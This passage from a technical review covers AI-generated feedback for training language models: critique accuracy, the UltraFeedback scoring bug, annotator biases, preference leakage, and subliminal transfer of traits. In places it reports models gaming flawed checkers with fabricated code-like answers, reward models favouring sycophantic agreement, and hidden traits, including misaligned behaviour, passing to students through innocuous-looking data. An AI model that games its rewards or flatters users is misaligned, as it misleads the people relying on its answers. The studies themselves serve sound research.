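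Each figure is a success or preference rate in percent. On programs and acronyms, a second attempt after a generic comment did nearly as well as one after specific feedback. Generic comments lowered the rate by 12 percentage points on sentiment, probably because a passage can still sound positive in several places and the reviser needs feedback that identifies them.

All these measurements use models from 2023, and current models make fewer such mistakes. In Tu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5, critiques matched an answer key on the AIME problems but fell well short of it on the harder OmniMath ones, so the errors seem to have shifted to harder tasks as models improved. There is less evidence from specialist fields, but agreement between models and an expert was low in Namazov and colleagues' legal test, so there is little reason to assume that the problem has gone.

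### When a right-or-wrong signal does better than an explanation

An explanation is more informative than a bare verdict only if the explanation is true. In Madaan and colleagues' mathematics test, the models' own written feedback was unreliable and raised the share of problems solved by at most 0.2 points. The gain rose to more than 5 points when a reliable outside source indicated whether the model's current answer was wrong.

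A model told only that its solution is wrong has to recheck all of it. If a critique places the error in a correct step, the model goes back to that step and may spoil it while leaving the real error in place. If the critique lists no errors, the model stops looking for them.

Whether explanations are worth having therefore depends on how often they are right. Suppose a correct critique lets the student fix 60 percent of its wrong answers, a false critique 5 percent, and the bare word "wrong" 30 percent. If a share q of the critiques is correct, critiques come out ahead when

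60q + 5(1 − q) > 30

which holds when q is above about 0.45. These numbers are only an illustration, but a developer can measure the real ones on a small set of answers. Song and colleagues' experiment on logic puzzles, where critiques trained the student better than bare verdicts did, probably lay above the line. GPT-5 mini's critiques on OmniMath lay below it.

These comparisons also give the bare signal an advantage, because it usually comes from an answer key and is always right. A verdict from the annotator would be wrong whenever the annotator misjudged the answer. Where a key exists, it makes sense to put the correct answer in the annotator's prompt and ask for the explanation, as Gu and colleagues did. The hospital has no key for most patients' questions. Its developer might still find that the annotator reliably notices when advice on a certain class of medicines is wrong but explains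 the problem badly. The developer could then keep the verdicts for those drafts and drop the explanations.

In the failures Madaan and colleagues reported, feedback that suggested an unsuitable fix was nearly twice as common as feedback that put the error in the wrong place. An annotator may therefore often be better at finding errors than at fixing them. Asking it only to identify the error, and leaving the correction to a model that can make it, might avoid many bad suggestions. None of these studies tested this directly.

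### Why invented flaws become more common as the student improves

Suppose an annotator flags 90 percent of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 15 percent of sound ones. If only 10 percent of outputs are flawed, then out of 1,000 outputs it flags 90 of the 100 flawed ones and 135 of the 900 sound ones. Only 90 of its 225 flags, or 40 percent, are correct.

In general, if p is the share of outputs that are flawed, d the share of flawed outputs that the annotator flags and f the share of sound outputs that it flags, then

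share of complaints that are justified = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Training lowers p. The table follows the same annotator, with the same error rates, as the student improves.

| Flawed outputs per 1,000 | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Complaints that are justified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 75 | 86 |
| 300 | 270 | 105 | 72 |
| 100 | 90 | 135 | 40 |
| 40 | 36 | 144 | 20 |
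| 20 | 18 | 147 | 11 |

The annotator stays the same throughout training, but most of its complaints are right at the start and nearly nine in ten are invented by the end. A developer who checked the feedback only on the student's early drafts would miss the rise in invented complaints.

Late in training, reducing the annotator's false alarms helps more than catching more real flaws. At 100 flawed outputs per 1,000, flagging every flawed output would raise the justified share of criticisms only from 40 to 43 percent. Cutting false alarms from 15 to 5 percent would raise it to 67 percent, and cutting them to 1 percent would raise it to 91 percent. The annotator's need to recognize good work is another reason to include faultless outputs among the exemplars.

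Zhang and colleagues trained models to check mathematics, one on human labels and another on Qwen's labels. On olympiad problems, the model trained on human labels had the better F1 because it located more of the errors, 29.8 percent against 22.3 percent. But it also wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of sound solutions, against 4.6 percent for the other. If only a tenth of the solutions were flawed, the model trained on Qwen's labels would give more accurate feedback, with at most 35 percent of its complaints being right, compared with at most 19 percent for the model trained on human labels. The true shares would be lower, because some complaints about flawed solutions point to the wrong step.

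In practice d and f also change. The flaws that survive training are probably subtler than those that disappear, so the annotator will catch a smaller share of them, and the actual figures may be worse than those in the table. But sound answers may also become more clearly sound and draw fewer false complaints. The only way to know is to measure both rates again on the student's recent outputs.

Published quality figures are little help in judging how often a critic objects to good answers, because many tests contain few good answers. Sun and colleagues graded critiques only of answers known to contain flaws, so their precision figures don't measure this. In Gu and colleagues' evaluation set, by contrast, none of the three critics found fault with 57 percent of the explanations. The 92 percent approval rate covers a sample from the rest. Counting the critics' silence on the 57 percent as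 correct, because crowdworkers had found no fault with those explanations either, raises the rate to 96 percent. Yet when Gu and colleagues trained their small critics, they made sure that at least half of the training critiques identified a flaw. That stops a critic from approving everything, but it could also train it to report flaws more often than they occur.

The training method can avoid the problem or make it worse. Chen and colleagues asked for critiques only of programs that had failed their tests, so every program under review was flawed. If a developer has no tests and trains on a refinement wherever the annotator complains, more and more of the refinements will be unnecessary changes to correct answers as the student improves.

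### UltraFeedback: useless answers with top marks

*ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known collections of model feedback, once had the sixth error in the table at the start of this section, a score that contradicts its text. The researchers gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then annotated the 255,864 responses in two ways.

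GPT-4 rated all four responses to a prompt together, scoring each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a reason for every score. For the critiques, it took one response at a time, wrote tutor-style advice on how to improve it, and gave an overall score. The dataset therefore had two independent assessments of each response that could be checked against each other.

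The developers of Zephyr, an open chat model with 7 billion weights, trained it by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts a student to prefer the chosen response in each pair to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The developers used the response with the highest overall score as the chosen one.

In late 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes tools for reviewing training data, sorted the dataset's examples by the score of the chosen response and began reading from the top. Many of the best-scored responses were poor. When the staff displayed GPT-4's critique next to each response, they found highly negative comments beside scores of 10, the maximum.

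dvsrepo (2023), a member of the Argilla team, reported the fault publicly on 27 November 2023 in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*. Responses that deserved the lowest score, 1 or less, had received a 10, or sometimes an 8.0 or 7.5. dvsrepo read a few hundred responses with a 10 and judged most of them totally useless according to the critiques attached to them. In one of the report's examples, a model asked to act as a bank's customer-service chatbot returned nothing. In another, a model asked to turn a scientific fact into a question instead offered to help with other queries.

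To find the rest, a colleague ran the critiques of the best-scored responses through a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. About 1,800 responses had a score of 10 but a clearly negative critique. Negative critiques of responses scored from 8 up to 10 were mostly harmless, since the answers were imperfect but acceptable. The classifier missed some cases. It rated the critique of the empty chatbot response 99 percent positive, probably because GPT-4 had phrased it as polite encouragement. Argilla later put the number of problematic examples at about 2,000.

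That is only 3 percent of the prompts, but the fault was especially harmful because the response with the highest score became the chosen one. A useless response with a false 10 was therefore almost always chosen, and the student learned to prefer it to a better answer. Any method that picks the top-scored item will also favor falsely high scores.

GPT-4 seems to have judged these responses correctly, since its critiques described the faults accurately and the error was in the stored scores. The altered scores are also ten times the originals regardless of what the responses said, with 1 becoming 10, 0.8 becoming 8.0 and 0.75 becoming 7.5. A program might do this if it treated a very low score as a fraction of the full mark. dvsrepo called the fault a bug without tracing it to a line of code, and suggested dividing the affected scores by ten. A better annotator or better exemplars would not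 have prevented a fault like this. If GPT-4 had praised the empty response, the error would have been the model's, and fixing the program would not have removed it.

Argilla dropped the overall score without waiting for corrected scores, and used the average of the four ratings to choose the best response. It then trained a model called Notus on the new pairs, otherwise following Zephyr's recipe. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, Zephyr's developers ran an additional experiment to validate the new selection method.

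| Test | Zephyr (overall score) | Notus (average of four ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, wins against a reference model (%) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Average of seven academic tests (%) | 52.15 | 52.89 |

These differences are too small to show that the new data was better. The academic average also includes TruthfulQA, whose questions were among UltraFeedback's prompts, so both models had trained on them. Hundreds of empty or irrelevant responses marked as ideal had barely changed the scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the data.

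The new method changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts. The score fault can account for only about 3 percent, so nearly all the changes happened because GPT-4's overall scores and its detailed ratings favoured different responses. Cui and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two kinds of score when they trained reward models. The model trained with the detailed ratings matched human preferences 71.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 69.9 percent for the one trained with the overall scores. On WebGPT, a set of preferences between answers to questions, the figures were 65.2 and 62.0 percent. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate aspects are easier to judge, and that seeing all four responses together kept GPT-4's standards consistent. If they used the scores before correction, the fault may also have contributed. Argilla said it didn't know which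 kind of score would work better once the critique scores were repaired.

Averaging the ratings also means deciding what counts as good. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study of UltraFeedback's labels, points out that when each prompt gets a single verdict, one response has to win even if the more helpful response is less safe. An answer about medicines that gives an anxious patient full dosing instructions could win on helpfulness even though a pharmacist would reject it.

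## Systematic biases the student learns from the annotator

Random mistakes in preference labels mostly cancel out over 20,000 drafts, but a bias doesn't. If the annotator slightly favours longer answers, it does so in every pair, and the student learns to write longer answers.

### Why bias does more harm than noise

Suppose people would prefer the first of two drafts with probability p, and the annotator reports their preference but flips the label at random with probability e. The first draft wins if people prefer it and the label stays as it is, or if they don't and the label flips:

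p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

With e = 0.2, a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.56. Every preference moves towards 0.5, but none crosses it while e is below 0.5, so the better draft still wins more often. More data makes up for the weaker signal. The distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so detecting it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times at e = 0.4.

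Now suppose the annotator never flips a label but adds a bonus b for every extra hundred words. If Δq is the difference in quality between the drafts and ΔL the difference in length, in hundreds of words, then

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δq + b·ΔL)))

Suppose the first of two drafts is better by Δq = 1, so that people prefer it 73 percent of the time, but the second is 200 words longer. With a length bias of b = 0.8 per hundred words, the difference becomes 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the annotator prefers the first draft only 35 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to 100 labels on such pairs would estimate the difference as −0.6, with a standard error of about 0.21. With 10,000 labels the standard error falls to 0.02, but the estimate is still −0.6 instead of 1. The student can then gain 0.8 in reward by adding a hundred words, regardless of their content.

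A bias that affects every draft equally does much less harm than one that raises scores for features the student can change. If an annotator marks everything one point too low, each comparison stays the same. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in the ratings barely affected the reward models.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared noise and bias in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced errors into an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with a made-up result, and accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi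 (2026), gives the final accuracy as 85.6 percent with an accurate checker, 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python".

Noise can be harmful, though. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40 percent of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30 percent were flipped.

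It also matters which labels are wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on human preferences with some labels flipped. Flipping the 30 percent of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30 percent with the clearest winners left most of it intact. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs, so the formula above is optimistic. Noise can also produce a bias. Flipping half the labels, which leaves no information about quality, raised the correlation between reward and length from 0.16 to 0.39.

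### Position

Annotators often favour a draft because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues showed pairs of summaries to three sizes of PaLM 2, presenting each pair in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times for 18 percent of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56 percent. In those cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second. Lee and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on content and less on position.

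Newer models differ widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models in March and April 2026. They presented each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The deviation was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The last two also gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts, so repeating a question in the same order wouldn't have exposed their bias.

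Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 deviated by only 4.1 points in that test. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the model on pairs of summaries in both orders, it gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs. On 794 of these, it chose whichever summary came second. A developer therefore needs to measure position bias on the drafts the annotator will review.

The usual remedy is to label each pair in both orders and average. Suppose draft A contains the alcohol warning and draft B doesn't, and an unbiased annotator would prefer A with probability 0.6. That is 0.41 in log-odds, the scale used for the length bonus above. The biased annotator adds a bonus of 1 to whichever draft comes first.

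| Order | Log-odds for A | Probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.41 + 1 = 1.41 | 0.80 |
| B first | 0.41 − 1 = −0.59 | 0.36 |
| Average of the two probabilities | | 0.58 |

A single label would have favoured A strongly or favoured B, depending only on the order. The average is close to 0.6. With a position bonus of 3, the two probabilities would be 0.97 and 0.07, and their average only 0.52. Averaging removes the bias, but when the bias is strong, it also removes most of the signal. Averaging the log-odds would recover 0.6 exactly in this example, but only because the bonus is the same size in both orders.

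Even without averaging, the student can't learn much from position bias if the order is random, because position isn't a property of the answer, so the bias acts like noise. It becomes a problem when the order follows a rule, for example if the student's newest draft always comes second.

The order in which a rubric lists its score options can also bias the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position, then combining the results. The same rotation works for the order of the criteria.

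### Length

Longer answers are often more complete, so a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. People do this too, which makes it hard to say when an annotator's preference for length is a mistake. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) therefore used human choices as the standard. GPT-4's rate of disagreement with people was 33 percentage points higher when they had chosen the shorter answer than when they had chosen the longer one. For GPT-3.5, the difference was 43 points.

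Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 21 models. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less for every model. This is reassuring about current annotators, but the study didn't test whether the models rejected short answers that people preferred, and it used only one prompt for comparing answers. Length preferences can also differ by task. Saito and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 rated short summaries higher for faithfulness and coverage.

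A single correction for length is unlikely to work everywhere. In Saito and colleagues' creative-writing test, the relationship between length and GPT-4's verdict had a different shape for each of three prompts. It is safer to annotate pairs of similar length where possible. The developer can also compare how often the annotator agrees with the pharmacist when the pharmacist chose the shorter draft and when the pharmacist chose the longer one.

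### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

Style is hard to study because its features tend to occur together. An answer with many technical terms may also be longer and more accurate, so a correlation can't show which feature the annotator rewarded. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

For each feature, the researchers took answers to 100 questions and had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate that feature. The rewriting could introduce other changes, so they had the model rewrite the result again without the feature. They then compared the two rewritten versions, which differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict served as the standard. The researchers tested four reward models and three general models acting as evaluators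 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

The preference models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations, compared with about half for random guessing. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models did worse than guessing, conflicting with people more than half the time. They did best on list formatting, where the rate was about 15 percent. The test pairs all exaggerated a feature on purpose, so the rates would be lower on ordinary drafts.

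The general models, which are closer to the hospital's annotator, were especially biased toward flattery. They chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. If a patient writes "I assume one glass of wine is fine with these tablets", the annotator could score an agreeable answer above a correction.

These biases come partly from human data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. The reward models then exaggerated such patterns. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest that vague statements may have a further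 advantage because they are harder to prove wrong and so are penalized less.

To reduce the bias, they trained the reward models further on a mix of counter-examples and ordinary preference data. To make the counter-examples, they took pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and labelled the altered answer as the worse one. The average conflict with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

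Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. Unlike the general models, the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the counter-examples made them choose such answers even less often, so a developer should measure a bias before correcting it.

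Reward models can favour agreement even when the user is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), researchers wrote prompts that pushed a model towards a biased answer and sampled 64 agreeing and 64 corrective replies to each. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

Annotators also defer to the developer. Wu asked models to compare two answers, then challenged their choice. The median rate of giving in across 13 models was 91.4 percent. A prompt that hints at the verdict the developer wants could therefore produce that verdict. Hiding which draft came from the newer version of the student would remove one such hint.

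These preferences can make a student worse while it appears to improve. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to label preferences and trained a student on them by reinforcement learning. ChatGPT tended to score detailed, attractive answers higher, even when correctness mattered more. Its labels matched human ones 78 percent of the time on open questions, but only 56 percent on mathematics and 48 percent on multiple-choice questions. After training, people preferred the student's answers more often in comparisons, yet the share of answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. The researchers concluded that people preferred the new answers for their style but found fewer satisfactory because more were incorrect.

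To address this, they first checked the final answer against a known solution, then compared the reasoning only among correct answers. Labelling accuracy rose to 80 percent on mathematics and 82 percent on multiple choice, and the student's satisfaction rate finished 2.08 points above its starting level. The human test had only 240 prompts, so the student lost about 11 prompts with the first method and gained about 5 with the second. The improvement in label accuracy is stronger evidence for checking correctness before style than the human test results are.

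### A preference for its own kind of text

Models often rate their own writing highly, but this isn't always a bias, because a strong model's answers may really be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controlled for this by comparing the rank a model gave its own medical answer with the rank outside models gave the same answer. Every model tested ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside models did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by about 8 percent, so hiding the names offers little protection.

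Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got a different result. They had models evaluate selections instead of generated text, which removed differences in writing style. Without authorship labels, self-preference disappeared. With labels, models raised the scores of selections marked as their own and lowered those marked as another's, whether or not the labels were true. The two studies are compatible if models mostly respond to a familiar style, which selections don't have.

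Familiarity can be measured as perplexity, which is low when a text is easy for a model to predict. Perplexity doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that were equally predictable to the models and still found self-preference on a coding test, though barely any on a medical one. The effect on the coding test was especially strong when a model recognised its own output. Some apparent self-preference may also be error on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes checking whether a model prefers its own wrong answers more than it prefers those of an equally capable model.

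Saito and colleagues point out that self-preference matters less when every answer under comparison comes from the same student. That holds for the hospital until the developer adds answers from stronger models to the student's drafts. In *HRLAIF*, ChatGPT annotated a set of answers to each prompt that included some of its own and some from GPT-4. The same problem arises if the annotator compares its own refinements with the student's drafts. A model from another family can make those comparisons instead.

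### Preference leakage

The annotator's preferences can also distort the evaluation of the trained student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the model judging a student is related to the model that produced its training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate students on each set of answers. The same three models then compared the students.

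The leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own judge with the average of its win rates under that judge and a rival. The score is the percentage by which the first exceeds the second, averaged over both judges. If the average win rate is 50 percent, a score of 23.6 percent corresponds to a student that wins about 62 percent of comparisons under its own judge and 38 percent under the rival.

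They distinguished three ways the judge can be related to the data generator: the two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through training, or both can belong to the same family. The table shows average scores on two sets of questions for students built on Mistral 7B. The data came from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 except in the inheritance rows.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score (%) |
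|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

The effect depends on which models are paired. It was 16.4 percent with Llama and Gemini but close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama. Both pairs with a large effect included Gemini.

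Leakage also depends on the training method. The 23.6 percent came from students that imitated the generator's answers. When the generator only supplied preference labels and the student trained on them with DPO, the score was 5.2 percent. The hospital would therefore expect less leakage from preference labels than from refinements the annotator writes.

The judges mostly couldn't identify their own students' answers when asked. A small classifier told the three kinds of student apart 82 percent of the time, so the training had left recognisable traces. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Much of the leakage seems to come from style that a program can detect, although traits can also pass to a student with no visible trace in the data.

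Using one model family as both annotator and evaluator hides the damage because both give longer answers the same bonus. Suppose training makes the student's answers 100 words longer and slightly worse, with Δq = −0.3. The evaluator adds a length bonus of 0.8, for a net difference of +0.5, and prefers the new student 62 percent of the time, while the pharmacist, who judges only quality, prefers it 43 percent of the time. A developer relying on the evaluator would release the worse model.

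Li and colleagues tried several corrections on answers that people had already judged. Changing the judge's prompt didn't help. Calibrating its verdicts on a separate set of examples worked best and cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

Switching to another company's model gives limited protection against these biases, because models from different companies tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Forecasting differs from grading, but Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for judges, in which nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent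 votes. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for combining judges, attributes correlated errors to shared influences such as verbosity and formality. An evaluator from another model family can reveal preferences peculiar to the annotator, but human evaluators are needed to find preferences that the models share.

### When one verdict replaces several experts

Experts often disagree for good reasons. Suppose six of ten pharmacists prefer a draft that sends a worried patient to a doctor, and four prefer one that answers the question directly. Labeling the first draft 0.6 would preserve this split. An annotator that always reports the majority view labels it 1 instead, and the student learns that the direct answer is wrong.

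*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements in human preference data came from sources such as unclear tasks and differing tastes in style, not from carelessness. Standard reward models and model judges failed to account for these disagreements. Collecting more data from the same annotator can't add the views that its labels leave out.

Asking the annotator to imagine a panel doesn't work well either. Muscato and colleagues asked small models to predict each person's label on offensive or abusive messages. The models tended to predict unanimous labels, although the human annotators agreed unanimously on only 42 percent of the items in the dataset of offensive tweets. When asked for probabilities, the models often gave stock answers such as 0.9 and 0.1.

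It is safer to have two or three pharmacists comment separately on some of the same drafts before the developer writes the prompt. If they disagree because the task is unclear, the developer can clarify it with a new line in the rubric. If they disagree because their judgement differs, the developer can keep their separate votes as a soft label or decide openly which policy the student should follow.

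### Human annotators are biased too

Defenders of model feedback can fairly reply that people have the same faults. The human choices in Saito and colleagues' data favoured longer answers, and Lee and colleagues' student models wrote longer summaries after training on either human or model labels. Human judgements can also be unstable. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. The participants missed 91 percent of the swaps, and many explained why the answer they had rejected was better. Most of the 15 models in a similar test almost always noticed the swaps, although several did much worse once the researchers removed the models' earlier reasoning from the prompt.

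Models probably learned some of their biases from people. Spiro found that human forecasting errors before ChatGPT's release followed much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87 based on only five topics.

The fairest comparisons give people and models the same items. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, models favoured vagueness and jargon far more than people did. General models also favoured flattery more than people did, but reward models favoured it less. Crowdworkers made the human judgements for every feature except vagueness, so the results for jargon and flattery may not hold for specialists such as pharmacists.

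Another advantage of human feedback is that ten independent raters with different tastes partly offset one another's biases, while one annotator applies the same taste 20,000 times. That advantage shrinks if the raters work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared circumstances can push many raters the same way, and that a reward model would learn even a shift from 0.50 to 0.53 in their preferences. The advantage disappears when one pharmacist writes all the exemplars. The annotator may then copy the pharmacist's habits, such as a liking for long warnings, and add its own.

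## Traits that pass to the student without appearing in the feedback

A developer can spot a length bias by sorting the data by length, but some traits aren't visible in the data this way. In experiments since 2025, student models have picked up another model's preferences from data that never mentioned those preferences. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

### Number sequences from a teacher that loves cats

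Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* the following year. In their best-known experiment, they tell a teacher language model that it loves cats, using a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation). They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers and filter out any reply containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student on the remaining replies. The student is a copy of the same model and never sees the instruction about cats, yet after training it names cats as its favourite animal more often.

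Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. With the model's usual system prompt, training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher raised the share of answers that named a wolf from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent. Numbers from a dolphin-loving teacher had no effect. The original study also found that the effect occurred for only some animals in open models, but it was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the effect also transmitted misaligned behaviour.

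Traits can also pass through data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight other kinds of task. When the teacher wrote summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions.

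Of these, paraphrases are the most similar to an annotator's refinements. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher that loved dolphins, after strictly filtering the content. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

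The original explanation relies on teacher and student sharing the same starting weights. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly Jδ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If training minimises the squared difference between the outputs, one step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between that step and δ is

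δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different and the overlap could be positive or negative. The argument applies to a teacher whose weights carry the trait, and it applies to the cat-loving teacher only to the extent that a system prompt acts like a small change in weights.

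### Preference labels from a biased annotator

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether an annotator could pass a trait to a student just by choosing between drafts, without writing anything for the student to imitate. Both models were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the student had no preference built in. The student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The researchers then computed how probable each sequence was for the annotator under a system prompt about loving a certain animal, and again under a neutral prompt. They labeled the sequence that gained most from the animal prompt as preferred and the one that gained least as rejected.

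They trained one student on these pairs with DPO, another on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and a control on pairs chosen with the neutral prompt alone. The table shows how much each student's preference for the animal changed relative to the control. The changes are in points on a measure based on the probabilities of multiple-choice answers.

| Animal | Normal labels | Reversed labels | Difference |
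|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

Reversing the labels reversed the shift for cats and lions, which is good evidence that the labels transmitted the preference. The preference for pandas hardly changed. When the researchers had each student write new sequences and repeated the process, the difference shrank for all three animals.

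This annotator's job was unusual, though, because subtracting the neutral probability removes nearly everything an annotator would normally judge by and leaves the effect of the animal prompt. Each comparison can also carry up to 4.3 bits, since choosing a best and a worst sequence from five has 20 possible outcomes. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as a single bit per comparison.

The researchers also tried a method closer to ordinary annotation. They showed the annotator two sequences in both orders and averaged the probabilities of its answers, much as Lee and colleagues do. If the preference had passed to the students, those trained on normal labels would have favoured the animal more than those trained on reversed labels on most questions. This happened on only 0 percent of questions for cats, 12 percent for lions and 34 percent for pandas, so the labels did not pass on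 the preference as intended.

When the annotator was fine-tuned to have the preference and also given the animal prompt, the figure rose to 84 percent for lions and 62 percent for pandas, but was only 2 percent for cats. The annotator was still prompted to choose by its "inner preferences", whereas a developer would ask it to choose by quality.

### Scores in reinforcement learning

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) dropped the subtraction and used the annotator's whole score as the reward. Their students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers, under rules that blocked the animals' names. The annotator was the student's own base model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list. The student wrote eight lists per prompt, and training raised the probability of those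 that scored above the group's average.

Kim and Choi paired each run with another that began with the same weights and prompts but used an annotator that preferred a different animal. They measured transfer as half the difference between the two runs' shifts in preference. They needed the second run because training also shifted the student's animal preferences for unrelated reasons, and those shifts varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the trait's effect.

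The experiment had 48 planned combinations of student, annotator type, list type and animal pair. Two failed a pre-training check on the student's lists. Of the other 46, 18 showed transfer and 28 did not, although most of the 28 had at least 16 pairs of runs.

The effects were small. Where transfer occurred, the student's probability of naming one animal relative to the other differed between the twin runs by about 7 percent on average and 18 percent at most. Kim and Choi sampled full answers in 12 combinations, and the choice of animal shifted in two of them, by less than a percentage point. Neither result is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

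They also trained on only the part of the score the two annotators shared. The student's behaviour changed about as much as before, but the transfer disappeared in both combinations they tested. This supports the claim that the annotators' differing preferences caused the transfer more strongly than a correlation would.

Less harmless traits gave mixed results. Kim and Choi prompted annotators to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and had them score lists containing none of these words. By the end of training, the student had moved towards the annotator's trait in four of twelve combinations and away from it in two. They detected no transfer in the other six. The answers the student's probabilities favoured shifted by no more than one percentage point.

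### The first-order account

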